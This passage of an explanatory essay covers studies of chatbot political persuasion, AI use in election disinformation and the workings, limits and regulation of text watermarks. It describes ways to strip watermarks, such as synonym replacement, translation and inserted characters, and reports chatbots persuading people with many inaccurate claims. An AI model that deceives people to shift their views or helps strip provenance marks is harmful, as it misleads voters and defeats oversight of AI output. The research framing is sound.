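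The cost estimate also covers only one item. If the propagandist wants 1,000 versions of the video for 1,000 different audiences, production costs $300,000 by hand and $3,000 with AI. With $30,000 for distribution, the total falls from $330,000 to $33,000, a saving of 90 percent. Conversation is an extreme case, because each person needs a separate one. So the argument depends on whether tailored messages and conversations persuade people better than a single video does, and in 2024 there was little evidence on that.

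Kapoor and Narayanan say their demand argument may fit best in polarised countries with close races, where the main parties can reach voters equally well and partisans already have all the misinformation they want. Simon, Altay and Mercier relied mostly on evidence from wealthy democracies with competitive media. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), which examines Mali and Ethiopia, warns that AI influence operations could do harm both where governance is weak and where political actors are well organised. It adds that a shortage of training data in local languages may hold back fully automated operations there.

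### What chatbots can do to people who talk to them

The largest test of persuasion by conversation is Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues' *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), which later appeared in *Science*. Each of 76,977 British adults discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models, most of which had instructions to persuade them. Participants rated their agreement with a statement before and after the conversation. A conversation with GPT-4o moved opinion 41 percent more than a 200-word message from the same model, and for GPT-4.5 the difference was 52 percent. The researchers estimated that a system combining every technique they tried would move the average participant by 15.9 points out of 100, and those who started out opposed by 26.5.

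Tailoring messages by giving the models information about the participant added only 0.43 points on average and never more than one point, so the 90 percent saving in the propagandist's example is on something of little value. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. Packing the conversation with factual claims did work, but the claims became less reliable as the models became more persuasive. In the most persuasive configuration, about 30 percent of the claims were inaccurate. The falsehoods may be a by-product, since telling one model to make things up did not make it more persuasive.

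In a *Nature* paper that Vargiu and Nai (2025) discuss in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, Lin and colleagues tested whether chatbots could change people's views of candidates as well as issues. Before the 2024 US election, 2,306 Americans chatted with a model that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Support for the favoured candidate rose by two to three points on a 100-point scale. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that likely Trump voters moved 3.9 points towards Harris after about six minutes. Lin's team ran similar experiments around the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. Waldron (2026) reports in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* that, across the two papers, opposition voters moved by ten points or more in many cases. Vargiu and Nai put the effect of ordinary political advertising on vote choice at less than one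 point.

The evidence so far is that chatbots persuade people, but human persuaders might do as well. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared the two in 18,978 conversations. AI moved opinion 4.6 points more than elite competitive debaters, even though the debaters had chosen the issues, prepared for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000. It also outperformed professional canvassers. But when the researchers made the AI write messages of human length at human speed, its advantage over coached debaters disappeared.

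That last result is a problem for the supply-and-demand argument that easier production is unimportant. In conversation, most of AI's advantage apparently came from producing text faster. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words at a time, while the AI wrote 294 words in less than a second. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted how far opinion moved, and participants mostly couldn't tell which claims were false.

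The effects fade. In the British experiments with GPT-4o, 36 to 42 percent of the effect remained after a month. In the comparison with debaters and canvassers, AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 over five to ten months, and the human persuaders' effect fell from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. A campaign using chatbots would do best to hold its conversations shortly before the vote.

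### Is distribution still the bottleneck?

Most political persuasion is limited by the difficulty of getting people to listen. These experiments avoided that difficulty by paying volunteers to take part. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) notes that Lin's participants also knew the AI would try to persuade them. Outside a survey, someone has to get a voter to discuss pensions with an AI for ten minutes. If 1 percent of voters do so and move ten points, average opinion moves by 0.1 points. An advertisement that reaches 60 percent of voters and moves them half a point shifts the average by 0.3 points, three times as much.

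*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) makes this comparison with more realistic figures. In two experiments with 10,417 people, chatbots persuaded about as well as videos, including real campaign advertisements. Including the cost of getting people's attention, the paper estimates that chatbots cost $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for conventional campaigning. But campaigns could scale up the conventional methods much more easily. The models tested are now old, and newer ones would probably be more persuasive, but that wouldn't by itself give a campaign more people to talk to.

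Recent elections mostly fit this picture. In October 2025, days before Ireland's presidential election, a deepfake news bulletin showed the candidate Catherine Connolly withdrawing from the race. She won with about 63 percent of the vote. In December 2024, Romania's constitutional court annulled the first round of a presidential election after intelligence reports described a coordinated TikTok campaign for one candidate. The alleged manipulation relied on networks of accounts and paid influencers to reach people.

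The US midterms of November 2026 were a much larger test. Walker (2026) reports in *More Than $137 Million Has Been Spent on AI-Generated Political Ads* that campaigns had spent more than that amount by mid-October, mostly on the Republican side. Javaid (2026), in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, describes heavy Republican losses. James Talarico, a Democrat and one of the most deepfaked candidates of the year, won a Senate seat in Texas. These outcomes rule out the more dramatic predictions, but they don't measure how many votes the advertisements changed, because the president's party usually does badly in midterms and we can't know how the Texas race would have gone without the fakes. Cailin O'Connor, a philosopher quoted in Axios' *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* (2026), points out that a voter may keep the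 bad feeling an advertisement produced even after recognising it as synthetic.

The argument is weaker where AI helps distribute misinformation. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that it had stopped an Iranian effort to place almost 100 fabricated stories in small and medium-sized news outlets around the world. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that the operatives had used ChatGPT to invent seven journalists and write their copy, some of which real outlets published. Good writing helped the operatives reach those outlets' readers. An editor might have caught the deception by telephoning the reporter, but OpenAI could see all seven invented reporters at once.

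In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) expect more ambitious campaigns, in which large numbers of AI personas coordinate and adapt to the people around them. These personas could spread one another's posts and make a fringe opinion look common, so they would target the distribution bottleneck directly. No one has a good measurement of how a swarm affects opinion in a real election. The Mali and Ethiopia paper calls swarms a plausible near-future escalation, which seems about right. If swarms work, limits on mass account creation become more valuable than detectors for individual fakes.

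Companies that run popular chatbots already have the audience. Based on the experiments comparing AI with expert humans, Hackenburg and colleagues warn that these companies could tilt political contests by deciding which positions their models will argue for. So far, though, *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) reports that only 8 percent of American adults had used a chatbot for information about the 2026 election, and that users ask for facts much more often than for advice on how to vote. In one audit it describes, answers about when, where and how to vote were generally accurate 92 to 95 percent of the time, with worse results in Spanish. An error rate of 5 to 8 percent is high for a question such as where to vote. Partisan demand does not explain these errors, which are a technical fault with a technical remedy.

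### Do the social remedies pass the same test?

Kapoor and Narayanan want structural and institutional change, and think that focusing on the demand for misinformation is a much more effective way to find remedies. Simon, Altay and Mercier recommend stronger journalism and media literacy. Neither essay estimates how much these measures would achieve, but other researchers have tested several of them.

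Media literacy programs teach people to judge sources and claims. In a 2020 paper, Andrew Guess and colleagues tested a short list of tips, modelled on a Facebook campaign, in the United States and India. Before India's 2019 election, Sumitra Badrinathan sent trainers to people's homes for hour-long sessions. She and others later worked with the government of Bihar, one of India's poorest states, on a four-month school course in 583 villages.

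"Prebunking" warns people about a manipulation technique, such as a false choice between two options, before they encounter it. Jon Roozenbeek and colleagues did this with short videos in 2022 and ran some of them as advertisements on YouTube. The closest thing to a direct trial of journalism is an experiment in which David Broockman and Joshua Kalla paid regular Fox News viewers to watch CNN for a month in 2020.

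| Remedy | Effect soon afterwards | Effect later |
|---|---|---|
| Tips, United States | Share rating a false headline accurate fell from 32% to 24% | Smaller, but measurable after several weeks |
| Tips, educated Indians online | 17.5% better at telling real headlines from false ones | Not detectable after several weeks |
| One hour of home training, India | No average improvement | No sign of a later gain |
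| Four-month school course, Bihar | Clearly better at telling true from false | Still present four months later |
| Prebunking advertisement on YouTube | About 5% better at recognising a manipulation technique, within a day | Not measured in the YouTube trial |
| Paying Fox viewers to watch CNN | Changed factual beliefs and some attitudes | Mostly gone within about two months |

These effects are modest, and most fade about as fast as a chatbot's. A 2025 paper by Rakoen Maertens and colleagues found that prebunking texts and videos can keep working for about a month, and that reminders help. Some outcomes also matter more than others, since a person who can recognise a false choice in a quiz may still believe a lie that flatters their own party. The tips also made Americans somewhat more doubtful of true headlines, although the effect on false ones was larger.

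Prebunking compares well on cost. The YouTube advertisements cost about five cents a view, so if they lead one viewer in twenty to give a correct answer they would otherwise have missed, each extra correct answer costs about a dollar. The Bihar course is the most convincing of these remedies because its effect lasted and spread to students' parents, but it needed teachers, classrooms and a willing state government. Like the banking rule in the fraud example, it is a slow reform, so it would not suit someone worried about an election next month.

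Support for journalism is reasonable in principle but has the weakest direct evidence. Suppose 5 of every 100 news items that people see are false and they believe 30 percent of those. Ending all belief in false items would correct 1.5 beliefs. Persuading people to believe two percentage points more of the 95 reliable items would add 1.9 accurate beliefs. Acerbi, Altay and Mercier made this argument with a simulation in 2022. But it treats every belief as equally important, and a false belief about the date of an election can keep someone from voting. American counties that lost a local newspaper had slightly less split-ticket voting afterwards, a sign of greater partisanship, but that doesn't show how much misinformation a subsidised newspaper would prevent.

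The evidence therefore supports the claim about the bottleneck much better than the claim that social remedies do more good. Kapoor and Narayanan's subtitle is "Technology isn't the problem—or the solution", and the second half doesn't follow from the first. If the difficulty of reaching people limits the harm, the software that reaches them is an obvious place to intervene. The Integrity Institute's *Don't Let Generative AI Distract Us from the Real Election Risks* agrees that most of the risks are old, and adds that platforms already know some effective ways to reduce them. In April 2020, for example, WhatsApp stopped users from passing on messages that had already been forwarded many times to more than one chat at a time. The company reported a 70 percent fall in such messages. That figure includes true messages as well as false ones, but the restriction slowed both without anyone having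 to determine whether AI had made them.

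## Measure what the technical fix can do: watermarks in AI text

Some decisions, unlike WhatsApp's limit on forwarding, depend on knowing whether AI wrote a text. A teacher may want to know whether a student copied an essay from a chatbot, and a researcher may want to estimate how much of the web is machine-written. The main technical measure available for text is a watermark, a hidden statistical signal in AI output that a detector with the right key can find. Watermarks are a good test of the claim that no technical measure can work, because their detection rates have been measured and there are theorems about their limits.

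An alternative to watermarking is to train an AI model to recognise unmarked machine-written text. Fairoze, Garg and Jha, who designed a watermark that anyone can check, argue that such detectors will make more errors as language models improve, because developers build the models to write like people. A watermark avoids this problem because it can be detected even in text that looks ordinary to a reader.

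### How a key can steer the choice of words

A language model writes one token (a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark) at a time. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and software then draws one at random according to those probabilities. Every's *Claude's Text Watermarking, Explained* (2026) gives the example "The weather today was cold and", where the most likely next word is "overcast", at 55 percent, but "grey" is also possible. If the software always took the most likely word, "grey" would never appear there.

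A watermarking system changes the random numbers used to draw each token. Normally nobody keeps these numbers. The system replaces them with numbers that look random but that anyone with the secret key can recompute, usually from the key and the last few tokens. To check a text, a detector recomputes the numbers for each position and tests whether the words agree with them more often than chance would explain. In most schemes, the detector needs only the text and the key, not the prompt.

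### Counting green words

The easiest scheme to follow is the "green list" that John Kirchenbauer and colleagues at the University of Maryland proposed in *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023). At each position, the software uses the key and the preceding token to split the vocabulary at random into a green list, which contains a share γ of the tokens, and a red list with the rest. It multiplies the odds of each green token against each red one by a fixed factor. A factor of 7.4, a common setting, raises a green token's chance from 50 percent to 88 percent when its only alternative is an equally likely red token.

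Someone who writes without the key will hit the green list about a fraction γ of the time. If a text has T tokens and g of them are green, the test is

z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ)).

The top line is the number of green tokens beyond what chance predicts, and the bottom line is the standard deviation of that number in unmarked text. For 130 green tokens out of 200, with γ = 0.5,

z = (130 − 100) / √(200 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 30 / 7.07 ≈ 4.2.

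Fewer than two unmarked passages in 100,000 would score that high. By choosing the threshold, the detector's owner also sets the false positive rate, the share of unmarked texts that the detector wrongly flags. A 1 percent rate requires a threshold of about z = 2.33, or 117 green tokens out of 200.

The score depends heavily on the length of the text. If 60 percent of the tokens are green, z is 1.4 for 50 tokens, 2.8 for 200 and 5.7 for 800. Four times as much text doubles the score because the excess of green tokens grows in proportion to T, while the noise grows with the square root of T.

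The drawback is that the green list changes what the model writes. Suppose the model gives one word a 90 percent chance and an alternative 10 percent, and the two fall on different lists. With the factor of 7.4, the likelier word's chance is 98.5 percent when it is green and 55 percent when it is red, which averages 77 percent. The alternative turns up 23 percent of the time instead of 10. This hardly matters if the words are "big" and "large", but it makes errors more common if the alternative is a wrong date.

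### Marks that keep the model's odds on average

Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist then working at OpenAI, had described a scheme without this drawback in late 2022. For every candidate token, the key supplies a number r between 0 and 1, and the software picks the token with the largest value of r^(1/p), where p is the model's probability for that token. If word A has a probability of 0.6 and r = 0.5, while word B has a probability of 0.4 and r = 0.7, then A scores 0.5^(1/0.6) = 0.31 and B scores 0.7^(1/0.4) = 0.41, so the software picks B. The exponent lowers the scores of unlikely words just enough that, over many keys, the software still picks A 60 percent of the time.

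The detector adds up −ln(1 − r) over the tokens in the text. The average per token is 1 in unmarked text and higher in marked text, because the watermark favors tokens with a high r. When the model chooses between two equally likely words, the average for marked text is 1.5, and with four it is 2.08. Over 100 two-word choices, marked text would total about 150, compared with 100 for unmarked text, a gap of five standard deviations.

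A drawback of Aaronson's scheme is that the same prompt tends to produce the same answer every time, because the key and the preceding words completely determine the model's choice of the next word.

SynthID-Text, which Sumanth Dathathri and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in *Nature* in 2024, keeps some of the randomness by holding a tournament. The software draws several candidate tokens using the model's own probabilities, with repeats allowed. The key gives each token a score, candidates meet in pairs, and the higher score goes through. Suppose a single round has two candidates, and the model again gives one word a 90 percent probability and another 10 percent. If the key scores the common word higher, that word loses only when both candidates are the rare word, so it wins 99 percent of the time. If the key scores the rare word higher, the common word wins only when it is both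 candidates, which happens 81 percent of the time. The average is 90 percent, which matches the model's original probability. Further rounds with fresh scores strengthen the signal. In a live trial covering about 20 million responses from Google's Gemini chatbot, users rated marked and unmarked responses almost identically. Anthropic based Claude's watermark on the same method, according to Simons (2026) in *Anthropic reveals how Claude secretly watermarks AI-written text*.

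OpenAI's textGrain, from October 2026, puts an explicit limit on how much of the randomness the key may use up. The measure is entropy, which says how unpredictable the next token is. A fair coin toss has one bit of entropy, and a token that the model is certain about has none. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee (2026), in *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect*, set out the procedure, which in outline goes like this:

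1. The key sorts the vocabulary into blocks and generates a table of scores, with a row for each block and a fixed number of columns. It also selects one column at random.
2. The software shifts probability towards blocks that score well in the selected column.
3. Two rules limit the shift. Averaged over the columns, every block must keep the probability the model gave it, and knowing the column may remove at most a set fraction β of the entropy.
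4. The software draws a block with the shifted probabilities, then a word from that block in the model's own proportions.

Xiang Li, first author on OpenAI's technical report, gave a simpler example in an interview with Fan Xiaoli (樊, 2026), *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”*. A model finishing a sentence about today's weather gives "warm" and "cold" a 50 percent chance each. Half of all watermark keys raise the chance of "warm" to 70 percent and the other half lower it to 30, so the average across keys stays at 50. Under any one key, the choice has 0.88 bits of entropy instead of 1, a loss of 12 percent. Letting the key use more entropy makes the watermark stronger but the text less varied.

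### Predictable text leaves little room for a mark

All four schemes need places where the model could have written something else. In Li's example, a word counts as a match if the key favours it. A text with 200 such choices would contain about 140 matches, which gives z = 5.7 under the green-list formula. But if the model has a choice at only 50 of the 200 words and is certain of the rest, those 50 contain about 35 matches and the other 150 contain about 75 by chance. The total of 110 gives z = 1.4, and the detector misses the text.

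Ordinary prose can be closer to the second case. In a 55-word sample paragraph, Every identifies eight words that the model could have swapped for a similar one. In its illustration, seven of the eight match the key in the watermarked version, and four match in the unmarked one. Seven or more matches would happen by chance 3.5 percent of the time, so a detector set to a 1 percent false positive rate couldn't flag even this strongly watermarked paragraph. Ten such paragraphs together, with 70 matches out of 80, would leave no real doubt that the text was watermarked.

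Computer code is even harder to watermark because the next token is often nearly determined, as Tsur, Long and colleagues (2025) point out in *HeavyWater and SimplexWater*. Kanchwala reports in *Anthropic Explains How Claude's New Text Watermark Works & Flags Its Limitations* that Anthropic warns Claude's watermark may fail on short or factual passages.

Watermarks can also add errors to factual text. In *Invisible Ink, Visible Lies*, Xue (2026) gave models a question and a document containing the answer, then compared marked and unmarked responses under the same settings. All six methods tested, including the green list, Aaronson's scheme and SynthID, added factual errors. Xue attributes this to two mechanisms: the mark sometimes changes a word that carries the fact, and a slightly different opening can draw the model's attention away from the document as it continues. Two corrections, used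 together, removed about 90 percent of the errors, while the detector still found 90 percent of marked texts at a 1 percent false positive rate.

This is hard to reconcile with the companies' own tests. OpenAI found no meaningful loss of performance on standard benchmarks when it marked the output of its Astra model, and Anthropic reports no practical effect on Claude's quality. This may be partly because user ratings and broad benchmarks are poor at detecting an occasional wrong date. The result for Aaronson's scheme is still surprising, since that scheme preserves the model's probabilities on average. But the average is over many keys, so it doesn't guarantee that any particular answer under one key is unaffected. A hospital or a court that wants marked text should probably run Xue's kind of test on its own documents first.

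### Detection rates in late 2026

OpenAI calls text watermarking and detection "early technologies with significant limitations" in *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (2026). Rijo's *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (2026) and Fan both report the company's test results, which are the most useful public figures for a current system. All the results use a target false positive rate of 1 percent.

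| Text | Share of marked passages that textGrain's detector finds |
|---|---|
| Psychology, 200 tokens (about 150 words) | About 80% |
| Psychology, 400 tokens (about 300 words) | About 95% |
| Mathematics | "Substantially lower" |
| 400-token editing test, no changes | 92% |
| Same test, 10% of words replaced with synonyms | 66% |
| Same test, 25% of words replaced with synonyms | 17% |

Changing a quarter of the words destroys most of the detector's ability to find the mark, partly because the secret numbers usually depend on the preceding tokens. A changed word therefore also spoils the numbers for the words after it. In a hypothetical scheme that uses the previous four tokens, a position still carries the mark only if it and those four tokens are unchanged. If 10 percent of tokens are changed at random, 59 percent of positions (0.9⁵) keep the mark. If 25 percent are changed, 24 percent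 do.

A designer can avoid this by using one fixed green list for the whole text, as Zhao, Ananth and colleagues (2024) do in *Provable Robust Watermarking for AI-Generated Text*. Changing a word then affects only that word's position, and 75 percent of positions would survive in the same example. But a fixed list is easier to work out from enough samples, and anyone who works it out can forge the mark. A study for the European Commission (2026), which called existing techniques promising, counts resistance to forgery as part of a mark's reliability and resistance to editing as a separate requirement, and a scheme can do well on one and badly on the other.

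*EntroBench* (2026), a benchmark for text watermarks, found that common things users do with AI text can also weaken the signal substantially, even when they aren't trying to hide the text's origin. A detector may therefore be unable to distinguish a student who tidied up a paragraph from one who tried to disguise it.

Longer texts make up for some of the loss. Detectors could still find a green-list mark in text that people had heavily rewritten, given about 800 tokens on average, with a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000. Newer methods may also do better. Mistral's *Keyrings and TextOrca* (2026) reports detection rates of 91 to 95 percent at a false positive rate of 0.1 percent, ten times stricter than OpenAI's target. The two companies used different tests, so their figures don't show which watermark is better.

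### How often a flag is right

The share of a detector's flags that are right depends partly on how many of the texts are marked, so a false positive rate of 1 percent does not mean that 99 percent of flags are right. If 10 of 1,000 essays are marked, a detector with that rate that finds 80 percent of marked essays would flag 8 correctly and about 10 wrongly.

| Marked essays among 1,000 | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
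|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 80 | 9 | 90% |
| 10 | 8 | 9.9 | 45% |

The detector is the same in both rows. In the second, a teacher who treats every flag as proof will accuse more honest students than dishonest ones. OpenAI raised this problem in August 2024 when it explained its position on an earlier watermark (The Decoder, *OpenAI has a highly accurate ChatGPT text detector but won't release it*, 2024). Even a low error rate produces many errors when someone checks a very large number of texts.

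A stricter threshold reduces false flags. At Mistral's figures of 91 percent detection and 0.1 percent false positives, a class with ten marked essays would produce nine correct flags and one false one. But raising the threshold for any given watermark also means missing more marked text. If we roughly assume that textGrain's scores follow a bell curve, a detector that finds 80 percent of 200-token passages at a 1 percent false positive rate would find about 53 percent at 0.1 percent. It would then flag about five of the ten marked essays and one honest one. A school would be right to prefer the stricter threshold, because missing a cheat usually does less harm than punishing an innocent student.

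Repeated checks make it more likely that an honest person will be falsely flagged. A student who writes 20 essays a year, each with a 1 percent chance of a false flag, has an 18 percent chance of at least one. If the school uses detectors from five companies, because each detects only text from that company's models, about 5 percent of essays that students wrote themselves will be flagged by at least one detector. Both calculations assume the errors are independent, which they may not be.

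A correct flag can also mislead. According to Fan, OpenAI's documents warn that the mark cannot show how much of a passage a person wrote, who is legally responsible for it, which account produced it or whether its claims are true. If a student writes an essay and asks ChatGPT to polish two sentences, those two come back marked. The detector is right to flag them, but whether the student has broken a rule depends on what the rule says about polishing. Finding no mark proves even less, since the text may be short, edited or from another company's model.

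### What the impossibility results prove

Mathematicians have proved that text watermarking has limits, but their theorems rule out less than sceptics often claim when they say it has been proved impossible. Goedecke (2026) argues for something close to the sceptics' view in *Text AI watermarks will always be trivial to remove*, but grants that partial solutions exist.

The best-known impossibility result for watermarks comes from *Watermarks in the Sand* (2023) by Hanlin Zhang and colleagues. They define a strong watermark as one that an attacker with limited computing power can't remove without noticeably lowering the quality of the output. They prove that no such watermark can exist if the attacker can do two things. The attacker must be able to tell whether a text is still a good response to the prompt, and to alter a text in a way that usually preserves its quality and, when repeated,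 can lead to very different good responses. The attacker doesn't need the watermark's key, or even to know which scheme the company used.

Both assumptions are plausible for ordinary prose, and they become easier to satisfy as AI tools improve. They are less plausible when the attacker can't judge quality. A student who doesn't understand the essay, for example, can't be sure that an altered version still makes sense. The theorem shows that a determined person can succeed, but not how many people will bother, so the detection rate for everyone else has to be measured. Some cryptographers have proved that, for particular schemes, nobody can remove the mark without ruining the text. They have to assume that the attacker has no other way to produce text of the same quality, because otherwise the attacker could ignore the marked model.

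Vinu Sankar Sadasivan and colleagues proved a different kind of limit in *Can AI-Generated Text Be Reliably Detected?* (2023). It applies to any detector, with or without a watermark. Let TV be the statistical distance between machine text and human text, which runs from 0 when the two are identical to 1 when they never overlap. Let AUROC be the chance that the detector gives a random machine text a higher score than a random human one, so that 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Then

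AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2.

At a distance of 0.2, the best possible detector scores 0.68. If models come to write exactly as people do, the distance falls to 0 and no detector can do better than chance.

This is a serious problem for detectors that work without a watermark. But a watermark deliberately adds distance that only someone with the key can detect. One warm-or-cold choice at 70–30 gives a distance of 0.2, but over 200 such choices the distance rises above 0.99 and the limit on the detector nearly disappears. Souradip Chakraborty and colleagues argued more generally later in 2023 that as long as any difference remains, a detector can find it given enough text. Rewriting removes some of the difference, so the limit matters most for short, heavily edited passages, where detection also does badly in OpenAI's tests.

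For textGrain, Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee prove a limit on detecting the mark in edited text. The limit depends on the share of positions that still carry the mark and the chance that the model writes something other than its most likely token. In a text of n tokens, the useful signal is roughly n times the product of these two quantities and the noise is about √n, so detection requires a product larger than about 1/√n. That threshold is 5 percent for 400 tokens and 1 percent for 10,000. If the product shrinks faster than 1/√n as texts get longer, no test can find the mark. The theorem describes a trend in ever longer texts, so these percentages are only a guide to where detection starts to fail.

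Aaronson's watermark can still be detected in some cases where textGrain's can't. The difference arises when the text is predictable, and can appear even in unedited text. The paper traces it to textGrain's fixed number of columns and finds that letting the number grow can make detection easier. It also shows that when a constant share of the text is still marked, the detector OpenAI proposed is less efficient than it could be, and it offers a better one that needs no extra information. So the 17 percent in OpenAI's editing test depends partly on the detector used, and better software might raise it.

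### Which uses the numbers support

Text watermarks are well suited to measuring AI use in bulk. A publisher who wants to know what share of submissions came from a marked model doesn't need to identify any of them. The estimate is

share = (flag rate − false positive rate) / (detection rate − false positive rate).

If the detector flags 89 of 1,000 submissions, the estimated share written by the model is (0.089 − 0.01) / (0.80 − 0.01), or 10 percent. The sampling error is about two percentage points either way, falling to 0.2 points with 100,000 submissions. The weak point is the assumed detection rate of 80 percent. Suppose the model wrote 20 percent of the submissions, but writers edited them enough to halve detection to 40 percent. The detector would then flag 8.8 percent, and the publisher would again estimate about 10. The estimate is therefore best treated as a minimum, and year-to-year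 changes are informative only if editing habits stay much the same.

Watermarks can also catch casual use. Li thinks that for now textGrain is mainly good against people who copy AI text and pass it on without changes. The formula for harm avoided gives an idea of the scale. Suppose students copy 1,000 essays of 400 tokens each. They get 70 percent of the essays from a marked model, and they leave 60 percent of those alone and replace a quarter of the words in the rest. With OpenAI's figures of 92 and 17 percent, the detector flags

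1,000 × 0.7 × (0.6 × 0.92 + 0.4 × 0.17) = 434 essays.

If word spreads and a quarter of the students who would have been caught switch to an unmarked model, 326 would still be caught. The shares are invented, but they show that a watermark anyone can defeat may still catch about a third of the copying. Such a watermark would be worth having if a flag leads to a conversation with the student, but much less so if it leads straight to a penalty.

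Watermark evidence is usually too weak to prove a case against one person. A reader commenting on the forum post *Is Text Watermarking a Lost Cause* points out that a court, a threatening letter and an internal rule each need a different standard of proof. One flag on a 150-word passage might justify a question. A long text with a very high score, or several independent flags, can establish almost beyond doubt that a model produced some of the words. Even then, somebody has to show how the words got there and whether that was allowed, and a student's drafts or an oral examination would be better evidence of that.

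Watermarks will not stop people who are determined to avoid them. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025) notes that the method depends on model providers adopting it. A person who runs an open model controls the software that draws each token and can leave the watermark out. For a propaganda campaign with staff and a budget, displacement could be close to 100 percent, in which case the claim that no technical measure can work is nearly true of watermarks.

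## Find out why a fix was delayed: text watermarks from 2022 to 2026

A watermark can't catch even casual copying until a company switches it on. OpenAI reportedly had one ready by about the middle of 2023, but did not announce text marking for ChatGPT until October 2026. The evidence on the delay points more towards competition between chatbot companies than towards the argument that cheating and misinformation are social problems, though it doesn't settle the matter.

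### What OpenAI had and what it said

Aaronson developed the watermark during two years of safety work at OpenAI, and said at the end of 2022 that the company planned to present it in more detail within months. The company didn't do so, and in January 2023 it instead released a classifier that guessed from a text's style whether AI had written it. By OpenAI's figures, the classifier detected 26 percent of AI text and wrongly flagged 9 percent of human text. OpenAI withdrew it that summer because it was inaccurate.

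OpenAI also ran two surveys in April 2023, which the Wall Street Journal later obtained. *There’s a Tool to Catch Students Cheating With ChatGPT* (Willison, 2024) quotes the results. People around the world supported an AI detection tool by four to one. Among ChatGPT users, 69 percent thought such a tool would lead to false accusations, and nearly 30 percent said they would use ChatGPT less if it had a watermark and a rival didn't. These results are compatible because readers and teachers would get most of the benefit, while ChatGPT's users would face most of the drawbacks.

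In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI and Google, voluntarily promised the White House that they would develop watermarks or other ways of showing that content came from AI. The detailed wording covered only audio and visual content, so OpenAI could leave text unmarked without breaking its promise.

The Journal revealed the unreleased watermark in August 2024. According to The Decoder's summary, the tool had been ready for about a year and releasing it was "just a matter of pressing a button". It was reportedly 99.9 percent effective given enough text, but that figure means little without a text length and a false positive rate. In June 2024 OpenAI had decided to look at less controversial alternatives. It also wanted a plan by the autumn for influencing public opinion and legislation, to protect its "credibility as responsible actors".

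OpenAI responded on 4 August by adding its reasons to an earlier post, OpenAI's *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online* (2024):

- Fake images and audio were widely considered riskier than text, so it had worked on those first.
- The watermark survived paraphrasing, but people could easily remove it by translating the text, having another model reword it, or asking for a special character between all the words and then deleting it.
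- It could stigmatise non-native English speakers who use AI as a writing aid.
- At scale it would still produce many false flags. Signed metadata would produce none, and OpenAI was investigating that instead.

The last suggestion was never promising for most text, because a paragraph loses its metadata when someone pastes it into an email. The list also leaves out the risk of losing users, which the company had measured sixteen months earlier.

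Google, by contrast, announced in May 2024 that it was marking text in Gemini with SynthID, though no law required it to. It later released the text version as open-source software, as InfoQ (2026) notes, and it now marks most of the text its AI produces, according to the Australian Computer Society (ACS). Google did this even though translation weakens its watermark too and a mark from Gemini could stigmatise the same writers, so neither problem made marking impossible. But Google had fewer chatbot users to lose in 2024, and at first it gave the public no way to check Gemini text, so users had less to fear from the mark. Google's live trial compared ratings of individual answers, so it doesn't show how users would react to a watermark they knew about.

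### What the European law requires

The EU's AI Act came into force on 1 August 2024, three days before OpenAI published its reasons, but the Act's marking rules did not apply for another two years. Article 50(2) requires companies that provide generative AI systems to mark the output in a machine-readable form and make it detectable as AI-generated. Their methods must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable "as far as this is technically feasible". The duty doesn't cover standard editing help that leaves the user's text substantially unchanged. Article 50(4) separately requires publishers to tell readers when AI wrote a text on a matter of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility.

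The details are in a Code of Practice of 10 June 2026, which six independent experts drafted. *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (European Commission, 2026) describes the Code as voluntary, but companies that don't sign it still have to obey the Act. *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) requires two kinds of mark on most content but accepts a watermark alone on plain text, which can't carry metadata. It exempts "very short text" but requires a watermark on anything longer than 200 tokens, even if detection is less reliable. At 200 tokens, OpenAI's detector misses about one marked passage in five.

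The Code also requires companies to offer free detectors and to open them to the public if the public may see the content. But while text detectors remain unreliable, companies may limit them to verified experts with a legitimate need, such as regulators, journalists, researchers and schools.

The law required systems launched from 2 August 2026 to mark their output from the first day. *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark* (Ball, 2026) explains that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, gave systems already on the market until 2 December. Nobody has to mark older content, according to Le360's *Anthropic begins marking Claude-generated content with invisible watermarks*.

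### How the companies responded

| Company | Which text it marks | Who can check for the mark |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | All text from supported Claude models, worldwide | Approved organisations, in a private preview |
| OpenAI | Eligible ChatGPT and Codex text in the EU; API customers anywhere can opt in | Researchers first |
| Mistral | All text in its Vibe app, with few exceptions; off by default in its API and Studio | Anyone, on a public web page |

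An API lets other companies build a model into their own products, so marking the API's output affects many services that don't carry the developer's name. Mistral explains in *Content authenticity and detection tools for generative AI transparency* that it leaves the choice to those customers because some may want to apply their own marks. *OpenAI starts text watermarking in ChatGPT and Codex for EU users* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) describes a similar option for OpenAI's API customers.

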